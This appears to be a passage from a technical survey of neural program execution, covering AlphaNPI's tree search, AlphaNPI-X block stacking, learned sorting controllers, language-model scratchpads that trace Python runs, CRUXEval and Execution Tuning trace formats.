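| SWAP | 0 | exchange the two elements | pointers on different elements |
| STOP | 0 | end the current program | none |

When a program calls STOP, the software checks the program's post-condition and gives a reward of 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The network receives no other feedback from the user.

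AlphaNPI's network keeps NPI's encoder, program embeddings and LSTM core, but programs no longer take arguments, and a STOP action replaces the stop probability. The network outputs a *policy* π, which gives a probability for each possible next call, and a *value* V, which predicts the final reward.

The hierarchy makes the reward reachable. For a list of n numbers, BUBBLE takes about 3n elementary actions and RESET about 2n, and BUBBLESORT repeats both n times. Sorting with elementary actions alone therefore takes about 5n² correct choices, or 245 for seven numbers. If BUBBLE and RESET are already learned, BUBBLESORT takes 2n correct choices, or 14 for seven numbers.

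### A search inside a search

Before each choice, AlphaNPI uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries out possible continuations in a simulator and spends more effort on those that look promising. Each point in the tree is a state of the environment, and each branch is an action. One simulation has three stages:

1. Starting from the current state, follow the action with the highest Q + U + L at each point until the search reaches a state it has not yet evaluated.
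2. Run the network on that state to get its policy P and value V.
3. Pass V back along the path and add one to the visit count of every action taken. If the simulation ended with STOP, pass back the actual reward instead.

Q estimates the reward that follows from an action. AlphaZero uses the average of the values found below a branch, because an opponent will choose some of the moves. A sorting program has no opponent, so AlphaNPI gives more weight to the best outcomes by weighting each value V in proportion to exp(V). For two continuations with values 1 and −1, the plain average is 0 but the weighted average is 0.76, which helps the search keep exploring an action with one good continuation.

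U encourages the search to try actions that the network favours or that it has seldom visited:

U(a) = c · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

Here N(a) is the number of earlier visits to action a, and c is 0.5. Suppose the search has made four visits, three to an action with P = 0.6 and one to an action with P = 0.4. The bonuses are 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 / 4 = 0.15 and 0.5 × 0.4 × 2 / 2 = 0.20, so the less visited action has the larger bonus.

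AlphaNPI adds L, a bonus for calling programs close to the caller's own level. It steers BUBBLESORT towards BUBBLE and RESET and away from single pointer moves, which are legal but would lead to very long runs. The search also reduces the reward of a successful run by 3% for every step, so a 20-step run counts as 0.54, and scores a failed run as −1.

AlphaNPI's main change to AlphaZero is how it handles actions that are themselves programs. When the search selects BUBBLE, AlphaNPI opens a new tree for it, with a hidden state of zeros and a reward based on BUBBLE's own post-condition test. Inside that tree, it may open another for COMPSWAP. If the inner program passes its test when it stops, the outer search resumes with its old hidden state and treats the whole call as one move. If the program fails, AlphaNPI discards the entire run and starts again.

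Discarding these runs keeps training stable. BUBBLESORT may call BUBBLE at the right time and still end with an unsorted list because BUBBLE ran incorrectly. Training on that run would teach BUBBLESORT to avoid a correct call.

### Training on the search's own choices

After 200 simulations in the sorting task, AlphaNPI turns the visit counts into probabilities π_mcts, raising each count to the power 1.3 to favour the most visited actions. If 180 simulations went through one action and 20 through another, the probabilities are about 95% and 5%. To explore during training, AlphaNPI samples its next action from these probabilities and adds random noise to the network's policy. In tests, it runs only five simulations per choice and takes the most visited action.

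It then trains the network to minimise

ℓ = Σ [ −Σ π_mcts(a) · log π(a) + (V − r)² ]

where the inner sum runs over actions a, the outer sum runs over stored steps, and r is the final reward of the run. The first term moves the network's policy towards the choices of the search, and the second improves its prediction of the reward. A better network guides the search to better choices, which then become new training targets. AlphaNPI therefore still learns from labelled steps, but the search produces the labels.

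AlphaNPI's curriculum starts with the level 1 programs and unlocks the next level when the lowest average score among the current programs reaches 97%. AlphaNPI practises more often on unlocked programs with low scores. At least half of its training data comes from successful runs, so rare successes strongly influence learning. Training took about two hours on a laptop with 12 processor cores and no graphics processor.

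### Sorting with and without the search

The researchers trained one version of AlphaNPI on a bubble sort built from loops, using lists of 2 to 7 numbers, and another on a fully recursive bubble sort, using lists of 2 to 4 numbers. They tested each version on 40 random lists per length, first with the search and then with the network alone.

| Version | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 60 numbers | 100 numbers |
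|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops, with search | 100% | 100% | 95% | 40% |
| Loops, network alone | 85% | 85% | 40% | 10% |
| Recursive, with search | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recursive, network alone | 70% | 60% | 35% | 10% |

With the search, the version with loops handled lists of 60 elements after training on lists of 7. The original NPI needed full traces for lists of up to 20 elements to reach about the same length. The recursive version with search made no errors at any length tested.

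AlphaNPI's perfect scores depended on its simulator and tests as well as its network. By itself, the recursive network sorted only 4 of 40 lists of 100 numbers, no more than the version with loops, whereas the network that Cai and colleagues trained on recursive traces had sorted 90 numbers without help. AlphaNPI's network probably had not learned every step perfectly, and longer lists give a small error more chances to occur. The search corrects such errors because it can try an action in the simulator and, if the action is STOP, check whether the post-condition would hold.

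To measure the value of the hierarchy, the researchers also trained AlphaNPI to sort with elementary actions alone, on lists of up to four numbers:

| List length | With search | Network alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 78% |
| 4 | 42% | 22% |
| 5 | 10% | 5% |
| 6 | 1% | 1% |

Without the hierarchy, AlphaNPI did poorly even on lists of four, which were part of its training, and its training time grew with the square of the list length rather than linearly. Hierarchy matters far more here than it does for controllers that learn from recorded actions, because a network that learns from a single reward has to find the whole sequence of actions by itself. However, removing the subprograms also removes their tests, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of shorter runs from the effect of rewards for partial progress.

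### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pillars and n disks of different sizes, stacked on one pillar with the largest at the bottom. The player must move all the disks to another pillar, one at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks need 4,095. After training on puzzles with two disks, AlphaNPI solved every test with 2, 5, 10 and 12 disks, both with the search and with the network alone.

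Much of the solution is built into the user's set-up. The actions either swap the roles of two pillars (source, auxiliary and target) or move a disk from the current source to the current target. When the program calls itself, the environment removes the largest disk, so the call faces an ordinary puzzle with one disk fewer. The network receives only five yes-or-no facts: whether each of three moves is possible, whether only one disk remains, and whether the puzzle is solved.

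A trained network often solves two disks with these eight steps:

1. Swap the roles of the auxiliary and target pillars.
2. Call itself to move all but the largest disk.
3. Swap the same roles back.
4. Move the largest disk to the target.
5. Swap the roles of the source and auxiliary pillars.
6. Call itself to move the other disks onto the largest.
7. Swap those roles back.
8. Stop.

The researchers prove that a network that does this also solves every larger puzzle. With three or more disks, the first observation is the same as with two, so the network takes the same first step. Each later step also matches, as long as the inner calls succeed. Those calls solve a puzzle with one disk fewer, so success with two disks implies success with three, then four, and so on. As in the proofs of Cai and colleagues, the argument works because each call is short and starts from a blank hidden state.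 It applies most directly to the network without search, whose choices depend only on its observations. Some training runs find a different solution for two disks, which the proof does not cover.

AlphaNPI has to be prompted to learn recursion. The user marks a program as recursive, and training then subtracts 0.9 from the reward of any successful run in which the program does not call itself. Without this penalty, the search would probably settle on a non-recursive solution, because the training puzzles are small.

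### What the user supplies instead

AlphaNPI learns without demonstrations, but it needs a test for every program, a list of the programs with their levels, and a simulator that can return to earlier states. It needs the simulator both in training and in use.

Whether this is less supervision depends on what counts as supervision. The user provides one bit of feedback per run instead of a label for every step. Writing a test can also be much easier than writing a procedure. For example, a user who knows no sorting algorithm can still write a check that a list is sorted, which takes one pass through the list.

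The tests for the subprograms are harder to justify in this way. A user who asks for BUBBLE and RESET already knows bubble sort, and the pre-conditions reveal most of the remaining plan. BUBBLE can start only when both pointers are at the left end, and RESET only when they are not. So after a pass through the list, RESET is the only level 2 program that BUBBLESORT can call, and after RESET it can call only BUBBLE. The encoder also indicates when the list is sorted, so the program can stop at the right time. For sorting, AlphaNPI requires the user to know the algorithm's parts instead of each step, which saves a modest amount of human effort. It would save more on a problem where someone can name and check useful subgoals without knowing how to reach them.

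### Planning for a robot arm

Stacking blocks with a robot arm is closer to that kind of problem, because it is easy to check that one block sits on another but hard to write the motor commands that put it there. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs for Continuous Control* (Pierrot, Perrin and colleagues, 2020) extended AlphaNPI to a simulated arm with four coloured blocks and two coloured zones. The resulting system, AlphaNPI-X, also plans without running the simulator.

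Training has three stages. A single network first uses reinforcement learning to learn 20 basic skills, such as stacking block 1 on block 2 or moving block 3 to the blue zone. Each skill takes 50 time steps. A second network then learns to predict where the blocks will be after a skill has run, so the system can skip the 50 steps in between. Finally, an AlphaNPI controller learns seven larger programs by searching through these predictions, without moving the arm. It trains on randomly chosen tasks instead of following a curriculum by level. An automatic curriculum based on recent progress did no better.

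During use, the system can follow its policy directly, plan a whole run in advance, or make a new plan after every skill. Pierrot and colleagues ran each program 100 times in the simulator:

| Task | No planning | One plan | New plan after each skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move all blocks of one colour to a zone | 68% | 95% | 95% |
| Stack all blocks of one colour in a zone | 82% | 92% | 94% |
| Move every block to its own zone | 2% | 54% | 63% |
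| Stack each colour in its own zone | 1% | 25% | 38% |
| Stack all four blocks | 2% | 19% | 31% |

Two versions of a standard reinforcement learning method without planning scored 0% on every task. Planning again made a large difference, and replanning after each skill helped most on the long tasks, where small prediction errors add up. Success rates on those tasks are still far below those for sorting. Elementary actions always worked in the earlier environments, but here the skills are learned and can fail, and searching over predictions can't guarantee that a block won't be dropped.

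Learning the skills took about 700,000 practice episodes, and training the predictor took another 50,000. Pierrot and colleagues regard the hand-written library of programs as the main remaining limitation. The user still has to list every program and its tests, and the levels restrict which programs can call which.

### Controllers that beat their teacher

Most systems in this line try to match a known algorithm. In *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*, Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind NPL, asked whether a network could do better. Their controllers have no recurrent memory, so no hidden state can drift during a long run. At each step, the network chooses an instruction from the current input alone, and anything it needs to remember must be stored in the environment.

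They first trained a controller to copy a simple sorting procedure on lists of 10 to 20 numbers, giving it the comparison between every pair of elements as input. It sorted new lists of those lengths, but only 72% of lists of five and no lists of 40 or more. They then limited the input to four movable index variables, the comparisons between the elements at those positions, and the comparison of each of those elements with its neighbours. This made the input the same size for any list, and the controller sorted every test list of up to 1,000 numbers.

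Imitation could only match the teacher, so the researchers added reinforcement learning with a small penalty for every step. Finishing sooner gave a better score. To help the controller find successful runs, they also kept a weak pull towards the teacher, by asking at each step which action the teacher would have taken. Finally, they added instructions for calling a function and returning from it, with an ordinary call stack outside the network, so that the controller could learn an algorithm like quicksort. It trained on lists of 30 to 50 numbers. The table gives the average number of steps per list:

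| List length | Quicksort (the teacher) | Reward and teacher | Reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 789 | 728 | 1,316 |
| 1,000 | 27,634 | 25,635 | 502,036 |
| 10,000 | 368,339 | 338,948 | not finished in 24 hours |

All three sorted every list they finished. With both signals, the controller used about 7% fewer steps than quicksort on lists of 1,000 numbers and 8% fewer on lists of 10,000, which is 200 times the length of the longest training list. With reward alone and no demonstrations, it found a correct but slow algorithm, whose number of steps grows with the square of the list's length. In the simpler set-up without functions, the teacher was insertion sort, and the improvement on lists of 1,000 numbers was only 0.2%.

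The controller's correctness carried over to longer inputs more reliably than its efficiency. In a second task, it had to find a number in a sorted list, with binary search as its teacher. On lists of 50, it needed 7.0 steps on average, compared with 9.2 for binary search. On lists of 1,000, it still always found the right answer but took 85.8 steps, compared with 21.8 for binary search. The number of steps grew slowly near the training lengths, as it does for binary search, but in proportion to length on much longer lists.

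The third task was the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Solving it exactly can take exponential time, so the researchers measured the best value found within a fixed number of steps. After training on 4 to 8 items, a controller that learned from reward alone found sets as valuable as those of an exhaustive search given five times as many steps, even with hundreds of items. It also did better than a controller that received the teacher's advice.

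Taking fewer steps does not yet save computing time, because every step requires a pass through a neural network, which takes longer on a current processor than the few ordinary instructions in a step of quicksort. Li, Gimeno and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future processors could include hardware for such networks. Users must also still design the inputs and instructions for each task, and the fastest controllers for sorting and searching needed a good algorithm to start from.

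## Scratchpads: a language model writes out a Python run line by line

Each controller described so far learned a few algorithms in a workspace designed for it. By 2021, large language models could write short Python functions from English descriptions without such a workspace. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) tested whether the same models could also predict what such functions return.

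They used Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 short Python functions written by crowd workers, each with a description and three test cases. Their largest model, with 137 billion weights, solved 59.6% of the test problems, meaning that at least one of 80 attempts passed all three tests. When they gave the model a correct function and one input and asked for the output, it was right 16.4% of the time from the code alone.

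Those two figures exaggerate the difference, because the first allows 80 attempts and the second only one. Only about 15% to 17% of the individual programs the model wrote passed their tests, though each had to pass three. When the model had to predict the correct output for just two inputs, its score fell to 8.6%, so it was about twice as likely to write a correct program as to predict two outputs of a program it was given.

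Although only the code determines the answer, including it in the prompt helped surprisingly little. With two example inputs and outputs and no code, the model scored 27.2%. Adding the code raised this only to 28.8%, the best result in the experiment. Austin and colleagues inferred that the model was not really reading the code to execute it. *Fine-tuning*, or further training on a specific task, raised the score with only the code in the prompt to 20.8%.

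### A trace as ordinary text

Nye and colleagues, including several members of Austin's group, used the same family of models but had the model write out the run as text, in a *scratchpad*, before giving the result. Reed and de Freitas had used the same word for NPI's grid of digits, but this scratchpad is part of the model's output.

The prompt contains a function, a line that calls it on a particular input, and a question asking for the trace. One example from the paper doubles a number twice. The notes after the # signs explain each line and are not part of the original:

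```
def f(v0):            # v0 is the input
    v0 += 0           # changes nothing
    v4 = 2            # sets a counter
    while v4 > 0:     # repeats until the counter is 0
        v4 -= 1       # counts down by one
        v0 *= 2       # doubles the number
    return v0         # gives back the result

output = f(8)         # runs f on the number 8
```

The trace alternates between the program's state and the line that runs next. It records the state as a dictionary of variable names and values in JSON, a common text format for data:

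```
state: {}
line:  def f(v0):
state: {"f": "<callable_object f>"}
line:  output = f(8)
state: {"v0": 8}
line:      v0 += 0
state: {"v0": 8}
line:      v4 = 2
state: {"v0": 8, "v4": 2}
line:      while v4 > 0:
state: {"v0": 8, "v4": 2}
line:          v4 -= 1
state: {"v0": 8, "v4": 1}
line:          v0 *= 2
state: {"v0": 16, "v4": 1}
line:      while v4 > 0:
state: {"v0": 16, "v4": 1}
line:          v4 -= 1
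state: {"v0": 16, "v4": 0}
line:          v0 *= 2
state: {"v0": 32, "v4": 0}
line:      while v4 > 0:
state: {"v0": 32, "v4": 0}
line:      return v0
state: {"f": "<callable_object f>", "output": 32}
```

At each step, the model has to choose the next line and then work out the new state. After `while v4 > 0`, the next line is `v4 -= 1` if v4 is positive in the latest state, and `return v0` if it isn't. The trace shows the result of this test only through which line comes next. To write the new state, the model changes at most one value and copies the others.

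Each state covers only the function that is running, so `f` disappears from the dictionary during the call and returns at the end. The states are in JSON, which has no tuples (Python's unchangeable lists), so tuples appear as ordinary lists. Placeholder text stands in for functions and custom objects. Two different states can therefore look identical.

Here the model writes 25 lines of text to arrive at one number. It writes each state in full, so if a program works on a long list, the model repeats the list after every executed line. Later work, including *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025), tests shorter formats, such as listing only the variables that change.

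### Why written steps should help

Nye and colleagues traced the failure of direct prediction partly to the fixed number of layers in a transformer. With a scratchpad, the amount of computation grows with the length of the run. If v4 started at 4 instead of 2, the trace would have twelve more lines, and the model would run through its layers once for every token in them. The 2024 proof by Li and colleagues supported this argument in theory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), describes transformers that write intermediate tokens as strictly more powerful than those that don't.

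A scratchpad also gives the model somewhere to store the state. In direct prediction, the values of v0 and v4 can exist only in the network's *activations*, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes the text. Once the model writes the values down, it can look them up using attention.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, found evidence that models do use written values in this way. ("Chain of thought" is now the usual name for written intermediate steps.) They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights to do long multiplication step by step, then changed one number in its working. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 during 8493 × 7, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, which is the correct result of following the altered working. In other cases the model ignored the change. When the multiplier was 1, it often copied the other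 number into the result, whatever the carry was.

Writing a value down also rounds it. Small errors in a value held in activations can add up over many steps, whereas a written digit is either a 7 or an 8. The IPA-GNN could blend the results of both branches of an if-statement, but a model that writes a trace has to pick one. The drawback is that a wrong digit or branch is entirely wrong, and later steps build on it, as they did on the altered carry.

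Nye and colleagues listed these points as potential advantages and did not test each one separately. They also found it useful that people can read a scratchpad and see where it goes wrong. In the paper's 2022 ICLR workshop version, they add that the model has to predict many more tokens, but each prediction is easier.

### Addition, polynomials and the role of training

Their first test was long addition, on models with 2 million to 1 billion weights. The scratchpad for 48 + 35 looks like this, where C is the carry:

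```
4 8 + 3 5 , C: 0
4 + 3 , 3 C: 1
, 8 3 C: 0
0 8 3
```

Each line removes one column from the problem and adds one digit to the answer, so the latest line contains everything the model needs to continue. The models trained on 100,000 sums of one to eight digits. Models with the scratchpad learned the task above a certain size, while even the largest model without it failed. On sums of nine and ten digits, larger scratchpad models did steadily better, and the models without a scratchpad failed completely.

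This is a short extrapolation, and later tests on other tasks were less encouraging. In the parity experiments of *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, models fine-tuned with a scratchpad made mistakes on bit strings longer than those in training, even in the first few steps, which they got right on shorter strings. They had probably not learned to find the relevant part of a longer input. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* had more success with a scratchpad in which each line copies the previous one with a few small edits. Some parts of its network could attend only to the most recent tokens, which makes copying easier. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the network added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, though results on longer sums varied considerably between training runs.

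The second test was evaluating polynomials such as 3x² − 4x + 6 at x = 2. The scratchpad lists the value of each term (12, −8 and 6) before the total, 10. With four worked examples in the prompt, the 137-billion-weight model was right 20.1% of the time with the scratchpad and 8.8% without it. A model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on 10,000 polynomials, scored 50.7% with the scratchpad and 31.8% without it. These scores are low partly because the model still has to calculate each term in one step, such as 7x³ at x = −6, which is −1,512.

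A model trained with a scratchpad receives more information than one trained on answers alone, so the benefit might come from better training and not from writing out the steps when answering. To check, Nye and colleagues took addition models that had learned to use the scratchpad and trained them further to give the answer directly. These models did no better than models that had never trained on the steps, so for addition the advantage seems to depend on writing out the steps when answering. Nye and colleagues did not repeat the check on Python programs.

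The way the steps are removed affects the result. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained the small language model GPT-2 Small to write out its working for multiplication. They then deleted the working gradually from the front, eight tokens per pass through the training data. After this training, the model multiplied two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy and no written steps, while a model trained only on answers scored 0%. Deleting the tokens twice as fast gave worse results on seven-digit numbers, which suggests that the sudden switch in the 2021 experiment could explain its negative result.

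However, GPT-2 Small could not absorb all the written steps for eleven-digit numbers. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to update a counter through as many as 25 steps, then removed the written steps in the same gradual way. As the steps disappeared, accuracy fell on sequences from outside the training distribution. Some models had apparently replaced the step-by-step method with a shortcut.

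### Running Python

The main experiments used the 137-billion-weight model on Python code. Nye and colleagues began with small generated programs like `f`, adapted from those of Bieber and colleagues. They used 400 programs for training and 200 for testing. After fine-tuning, the model predicted the correct output for 41.5% of the test programs with a scratchpad and 20% without one.

With three worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, the scores were 26.5% and 11%. The 26.5% would have been close to zero under the original scoring rule, because the model consistently named the final value `v0` instead of `output`. Nye and colleagues noticed this by reading the traces, and counted the value as correct under either name.

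They then turned to the human-written functions of MBPP. A function counted as correct only if the model predicted all three of its outputs, and they also checked whether each trace was exactly right:

| Method and training data | All three outputs | All three traces | Single outputs | Single traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 374 MBPP functions | 10.3% | – | 22.0% | – |
| Direct, plus model-written programs | 5.1% | – | 12.3% | – |
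| Scratchpad, 374 MBPP functions | 5.1% | 0.9% | 24.6% | 6.7% |
| Scratchpad, plus model-written programs | 17.3% | 13.1% | 35.5% | 26.8% |
| The same, plus single lines of code | 23.4% | 21.5% | 43.5% | 40.2% |
| The same, plus contest programs | 25.2% | 22.0% | 45.3% | 42.1% |
| The same, plus both | 26.6% | 24.6% | 46.0% | 41.9% |

At first, the scratchpad did worse than direct prediction. It got all three outputs right for 5.1% of functions, compared with 10.3% for direct prediction. That is about 11 functions against 22, so the evidence is weak. The scratchpad was slightly more accurate on individual outputs.

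More data reversed the result. The 137-billion-weight model wrote 80 programs for each training problem, and Nye and colleagues ran them, discarded those that crashed, and recorded the runs of the rest. This produced about 17,000 new programs. Many did not solve the intended problem, but they were still usable for training because the interpreter correctly records what a program does even when the program is wrong. Training on these runs raised the scratchpad's score from 5.1% to 17.3%. Direct prediction got worse when it trained on the same programs and their outputs.

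Training on two larger collections raised the score to 26.6%. One contained about 9 million examples of a state, one line of Python and the resulting state. The other contained 670,904 traces of programming contest submissions. Some of these programs crash, and their traces end with the error message. Nye and colleagues did not report results for a direct-prediction model trained on these collections, so the gap between 26.6% and 10.3% combines the effects of the method and the extra data.

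The traces also show how the model reached its correct answers. After training on the MBPP functions alone, it got 24.6% of single outputs right but only 6.7% of traces, so about three-quarters of its correct outputs followed a trace with at least one mistake. For the best model, the share was only about one in eleven, so a correct output was much better evidence that the model had followed the program.

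All these scores cover only the 212 of 500 test functions whose traces fit within the model's 512-token output limit for all three inputs. By a rough count, the loop in `f` could run about five times before its trace became too long. If the other 288 functions counted as failures, the best score would be about 11%. Direct prediction avoids this limit because it writes only the answer. Nye and colleagues treated window size as a separate problem and expected larger windows to help.

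The best scratchpad model was also worse at writing programs, solving 54% of the MBPP programming problems compared with 62% for the original model. Austin and colleagues reported 59.6% for the original model, so some of the difference may be variation between runs. The result does not support Nye and colleagues' hope that networks that represent what code does would also be better at writing it. Austin and colleagues had seen a small improvement in program writing after fine-tuning their largest model on program outputs, so the effect may depend on the training data. Later projects, including Code World Model, trained on traces at a much larger scale.

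*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, from October 2026, uses 400 cases, mostly from difficult programming contests. With its reasoning mode set to high, which lets it write steps before answering, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 93.0% of final outputs on inputs with short runs and 77.0% on inputs with longer ones. With reasoning at the minimum setting, it scored 46.2% and 32.9%. Models that answer at once have improved a great deal since 2021, but they still score far below models that write out their steps.

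### A page of text and a grid of digits

NPI and the scratchpad model both store intermediate results outside the network, where later steps can read them, but they differ in how they update those results. When NPI writes a carry, the network chooses the action "write 1 in the carry row", and ordinary software changes that one cell of the grid. The network can choose the wrong action, but each write leaves every other digit unchanged, and the grid always matches the actions taken so far.

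The model writes a scratchpad without help from other software. In the last pass through the loop of `f`, it has to pick the line `v0 *= 2`, copy it correctly, double 16, and write `"v4": 0` again. A mistake in any of these gives a wrong state. The model can drop a variable, change a value that the line never touched, or jump to a line that could not come next. Nothing prevents or corrects these errors, so the next step starts from the faulty state.

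The proofs by Cai and colleagues do not carry over to scratchpads either, because they rely on checking every situation a controller can encounter. A language model conditions each token on all the text so far, including the source code and every earlier state, so there are far too many situations to check.

A scratchpad needs much less design work than NPI's workspaces and labelled traces. A standard Python tool records the traces as text, and the model reads the program's source code from the prompt, so it can attempt to run any function a user types in.

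Some later systems fall between the two. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 59.5 million weights to run MicroPy, a simplified language that can still express any computation. The model writes one small step at a time, such as looking up a variable or replacing an if-expression with the branch that applies. Software then applies that step, deleting the finished working and keeping only its result, much as a call stack discards a function's variables when the function returns. The text therefore grows with the memory the program needs, not with how long it runs.

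The model was trained on random programs with traces of at most 128 lines. It then ran human-written programs, including binary multiplication, with traces of up to 7,552 lines, and got every token right. By contrast, *An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation* (2025) found that small transformers writing complete traces did well on familiar kinds of programs but failed systematically when the programs or their runs grew longer. Each step in that study was also trivial, and no test sequence was longer than those in training, so small steps alone do not guarantee success. Its models had to work from a growing record of the whole run, while MicroPy's software deletes finished work.

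## Execution Tuning: how detailed a trace should be and how much of it to keep

The scratchpad of Nye and colleagues repeated every variable after every executed line, so more than half of their test functions had traces too long for the model's output limit. Later researchers varied how much of the run each step of a trace covers, how much of the state it repeats, and how much of the earlier trace the model can still read. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) compared these choices by training one language model on several kinds of trace, a method they call *Execution Tuning*.

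### More programs and shorter traces

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Code Execution with Pre-trained Language Models*, kept the line-by-line trace and made more programs to record by altering programming contest submissions. They used 12 kinds of *mutation*, such as replacing a number, swapping `and` with `or`, or reversing a loop. The altered programs still give correct traces, as did the faulty programs that Nye and colleagues used.

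CodeExecutor trained on a curriculum that began with 9 million single lines of Python, then added 3.4 million variations on snippets from Python's official tutorial, and finally 2.8 million contest programs. On programs for contest problems absent from training, it predicted 48.1% of outputs and 33.4% of entire traces correctly. Training on all the data at once gave 45.9% and 31.0%, so the curriculum helped a little. Keeping the earlier data in later stages mattered more. When a version trained only on the newest data at each stage, the share of tutorial snippets it could trace dropped from 85.6% after the second stage to 8.4% after the third.

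*NExT* (Ni, Allamanis and colleagues, 2024) gave the model a real trace to read while it repaired a faulty program. The trace appeared as comments beside the code, listed only the variables that had changed, and left out the middle iterations of each loop. This way, 95% of the repair problems fitted into a window of about 2,000 tokens, compared with 60% in the format of Nye and colleagues.

At first, Google's PaLM 2 model explained the errors correctly only about 30% of the time. Ni and colleagues therefore had it write many explanations and repairs, kept those whose repaired program passed its tests, and fine-tuned the model on them. They repeated this several times. The share of programs the model repaired rose by 26.1 percentage points on one benchmark and 14.3 on another.

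### CRUXEval

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) became the standard test of output prediction. It contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and the resulting output. In one task the model predicts the output from the input. In the other it finds any input that produces the given output.

The language model Code Llama wrote the functions. The researchers gave it the name of a built-in operation on strings, lists or dictionaries and asked for a function that used it, along with some inputs. From about 102,000 candidates, they kept short functions that always give the same result for the same input and need no hard arithmetic, so that a good programmer could solve each problem in about a minute without notes. With 800 functions, each model's score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so small differences between scores mean little.

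GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs directly and 81% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Some of the remaining errors were on very simple code. For example, one function returns "Half Life" for numbers between 0 and 1,000 and "Not found" for larger ones. GPT-4 predicted "Half Life" for the input 6173 because its reasoning incorrectly stated that 6173 was less than 1,000.

Training on answers alone had limited effect. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Code Llama on nearly 140,000 input-output pairs. Half of the pairs used the benchmark's own functions with different inputs, yet accuracy levelled off below 70%.

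Ding, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *SemCoder*, used CRUXEval to compare formats for the written steps. They proposed the *monologue*, which explains a run in ordinary sentences and mentions only the values that matter. GPT-4o-mini wrote the monologues, and the researchers kept those that ended in the correct output. They then fine-tuned the same model, with 6.7 billion weights, on the same programs in four formats:

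| Training format | CRUXEval outputs correct |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, worked examples in the prompt | 41.2% |
| Scratchpad of Nye and colleagues | 50.6% |
| Trace format of Ni and colleagues | 50.9% |
| A shorter trace designed for the comparison | 55.6% |
| Monologue | 63.5% |

Some monologues reached the right answer through false steps, which a recorded trace cannot contain. The model still learned more from the monologues than from the traces. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the traces' redundant values and to the lack of any explanation of why one state follows from another.

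### Making 300,000 functions runnable

Most Python functions in public code come without the example inputs needed to run them. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues generated inputs by prompting Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, to write tests for each function, and by *fuzzing*, in which software automatically produces many varied inputs. They discarded inputs that caused an error and selected among the rest based on how many of the function's lines they reached and how much they differed from one another. This gave about 300,000 functions with an average of six inputs each, or more than 1.5 million runs.

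Execution Tuning recorded its runs with `sys.settrace`, a hook built into Python that calls a recording function whenever a program enters a function, reaches a new line or returns. The recorder saved the variables at each step and followed calls to other functions in the same file but not to imported libraries.

### Lines and bytecode

The researchers recorded each run at two levels of detail. The following function, which finds the largest number in a list, can illustrate both:

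```
def f(items):
    best = 0
    for x in items:
        best = max(best, x)
    return best

f([3, 7, 7])
```

A line-level trace has one step for each line that runs. A finer trace follows Python's *bytecode*, the simple instructions into which Python translates source code before running it. These instructions keep temporary values on a stack, which is separate from the call stack. In the second pass through the loop, `best` is 3 and `x` is 7, and the line inside the loop becomes five instructions:

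| Instruction | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| Load `max` | max |
| Load `best` | max, 3 |
| Load `x` | max, 3, 7 |
| Call the function | 7 |
| Store in `best` | empty |

The stack also holds a marker for the loop's position, which the table leaves out. Each instruction is easier to predict than a whole line, but a run executes several times as many instructions as lines.

### Full, compact and dynamic scratchpads

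Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also compared three ways of keeping the state. A *full scratchpad* uses the format of Nye and colleagues. A *compact scratchpad* lists only the variables that have changed. A *dynamic scratchpad* has all the variables but only one copy of them, which each step replaces. For `f([3, 7, 7])`, in simplified notation, they look like this:

| Line that runs | Full scratchpad | Compact scratchpad | Dynamic scratchpad |
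|---|---|---|---|
| `best = 0` | items=[3, 7, 7], best=0 | best=0 | items=[3, 7, 7], best=0 |
| `for x in items` | items=[3, 7, 7], best=0, x=3 | x=3 | items=[3, 7, 7], best=0, x=3, pass=1 |
| `best = max(best, x)` | items=[3, 7, 7], best=3, x=3 | best=3 | items=[3, 7, 7], best=3, x=3, pass=1 |
| `for x in items` | items=[3, 7, 7], best=3, x=7 | x=7 | items=[3, 7, 7], best=3, x=7, pass=2 |
| `best = max(best, x)` | items=[3, 7, 7], best=7, x=7 | best=7 | items=[3, 7, 7], best=7, x=7, pass=2 |
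| `for x in items` | items=[3, 7, 7], best=7, x=7 | no change | items=[3, 7, 7], best=7, x=7, pass=3 |
| `best = max(best, x)` | items=[3, 7, 7], best=7, x=7 | no change | items=[3, 7, 7], best=7, x=7, pass=3 |
| `for x in items` | items=[3, 7, 7], best=7, x=7 | no change | items=[3, 7, 7], best=7, x=7 |
| `return best` | 7 | 7 | 7 |

With a full or compact scratchpad, the model can read every earlier row as it writes the next one. With a dynamic scratchpad, it predicts the next row from the source code and the latest row, so the text it reads stays about the same length however long the program runs, much like the grid that NPI edits.

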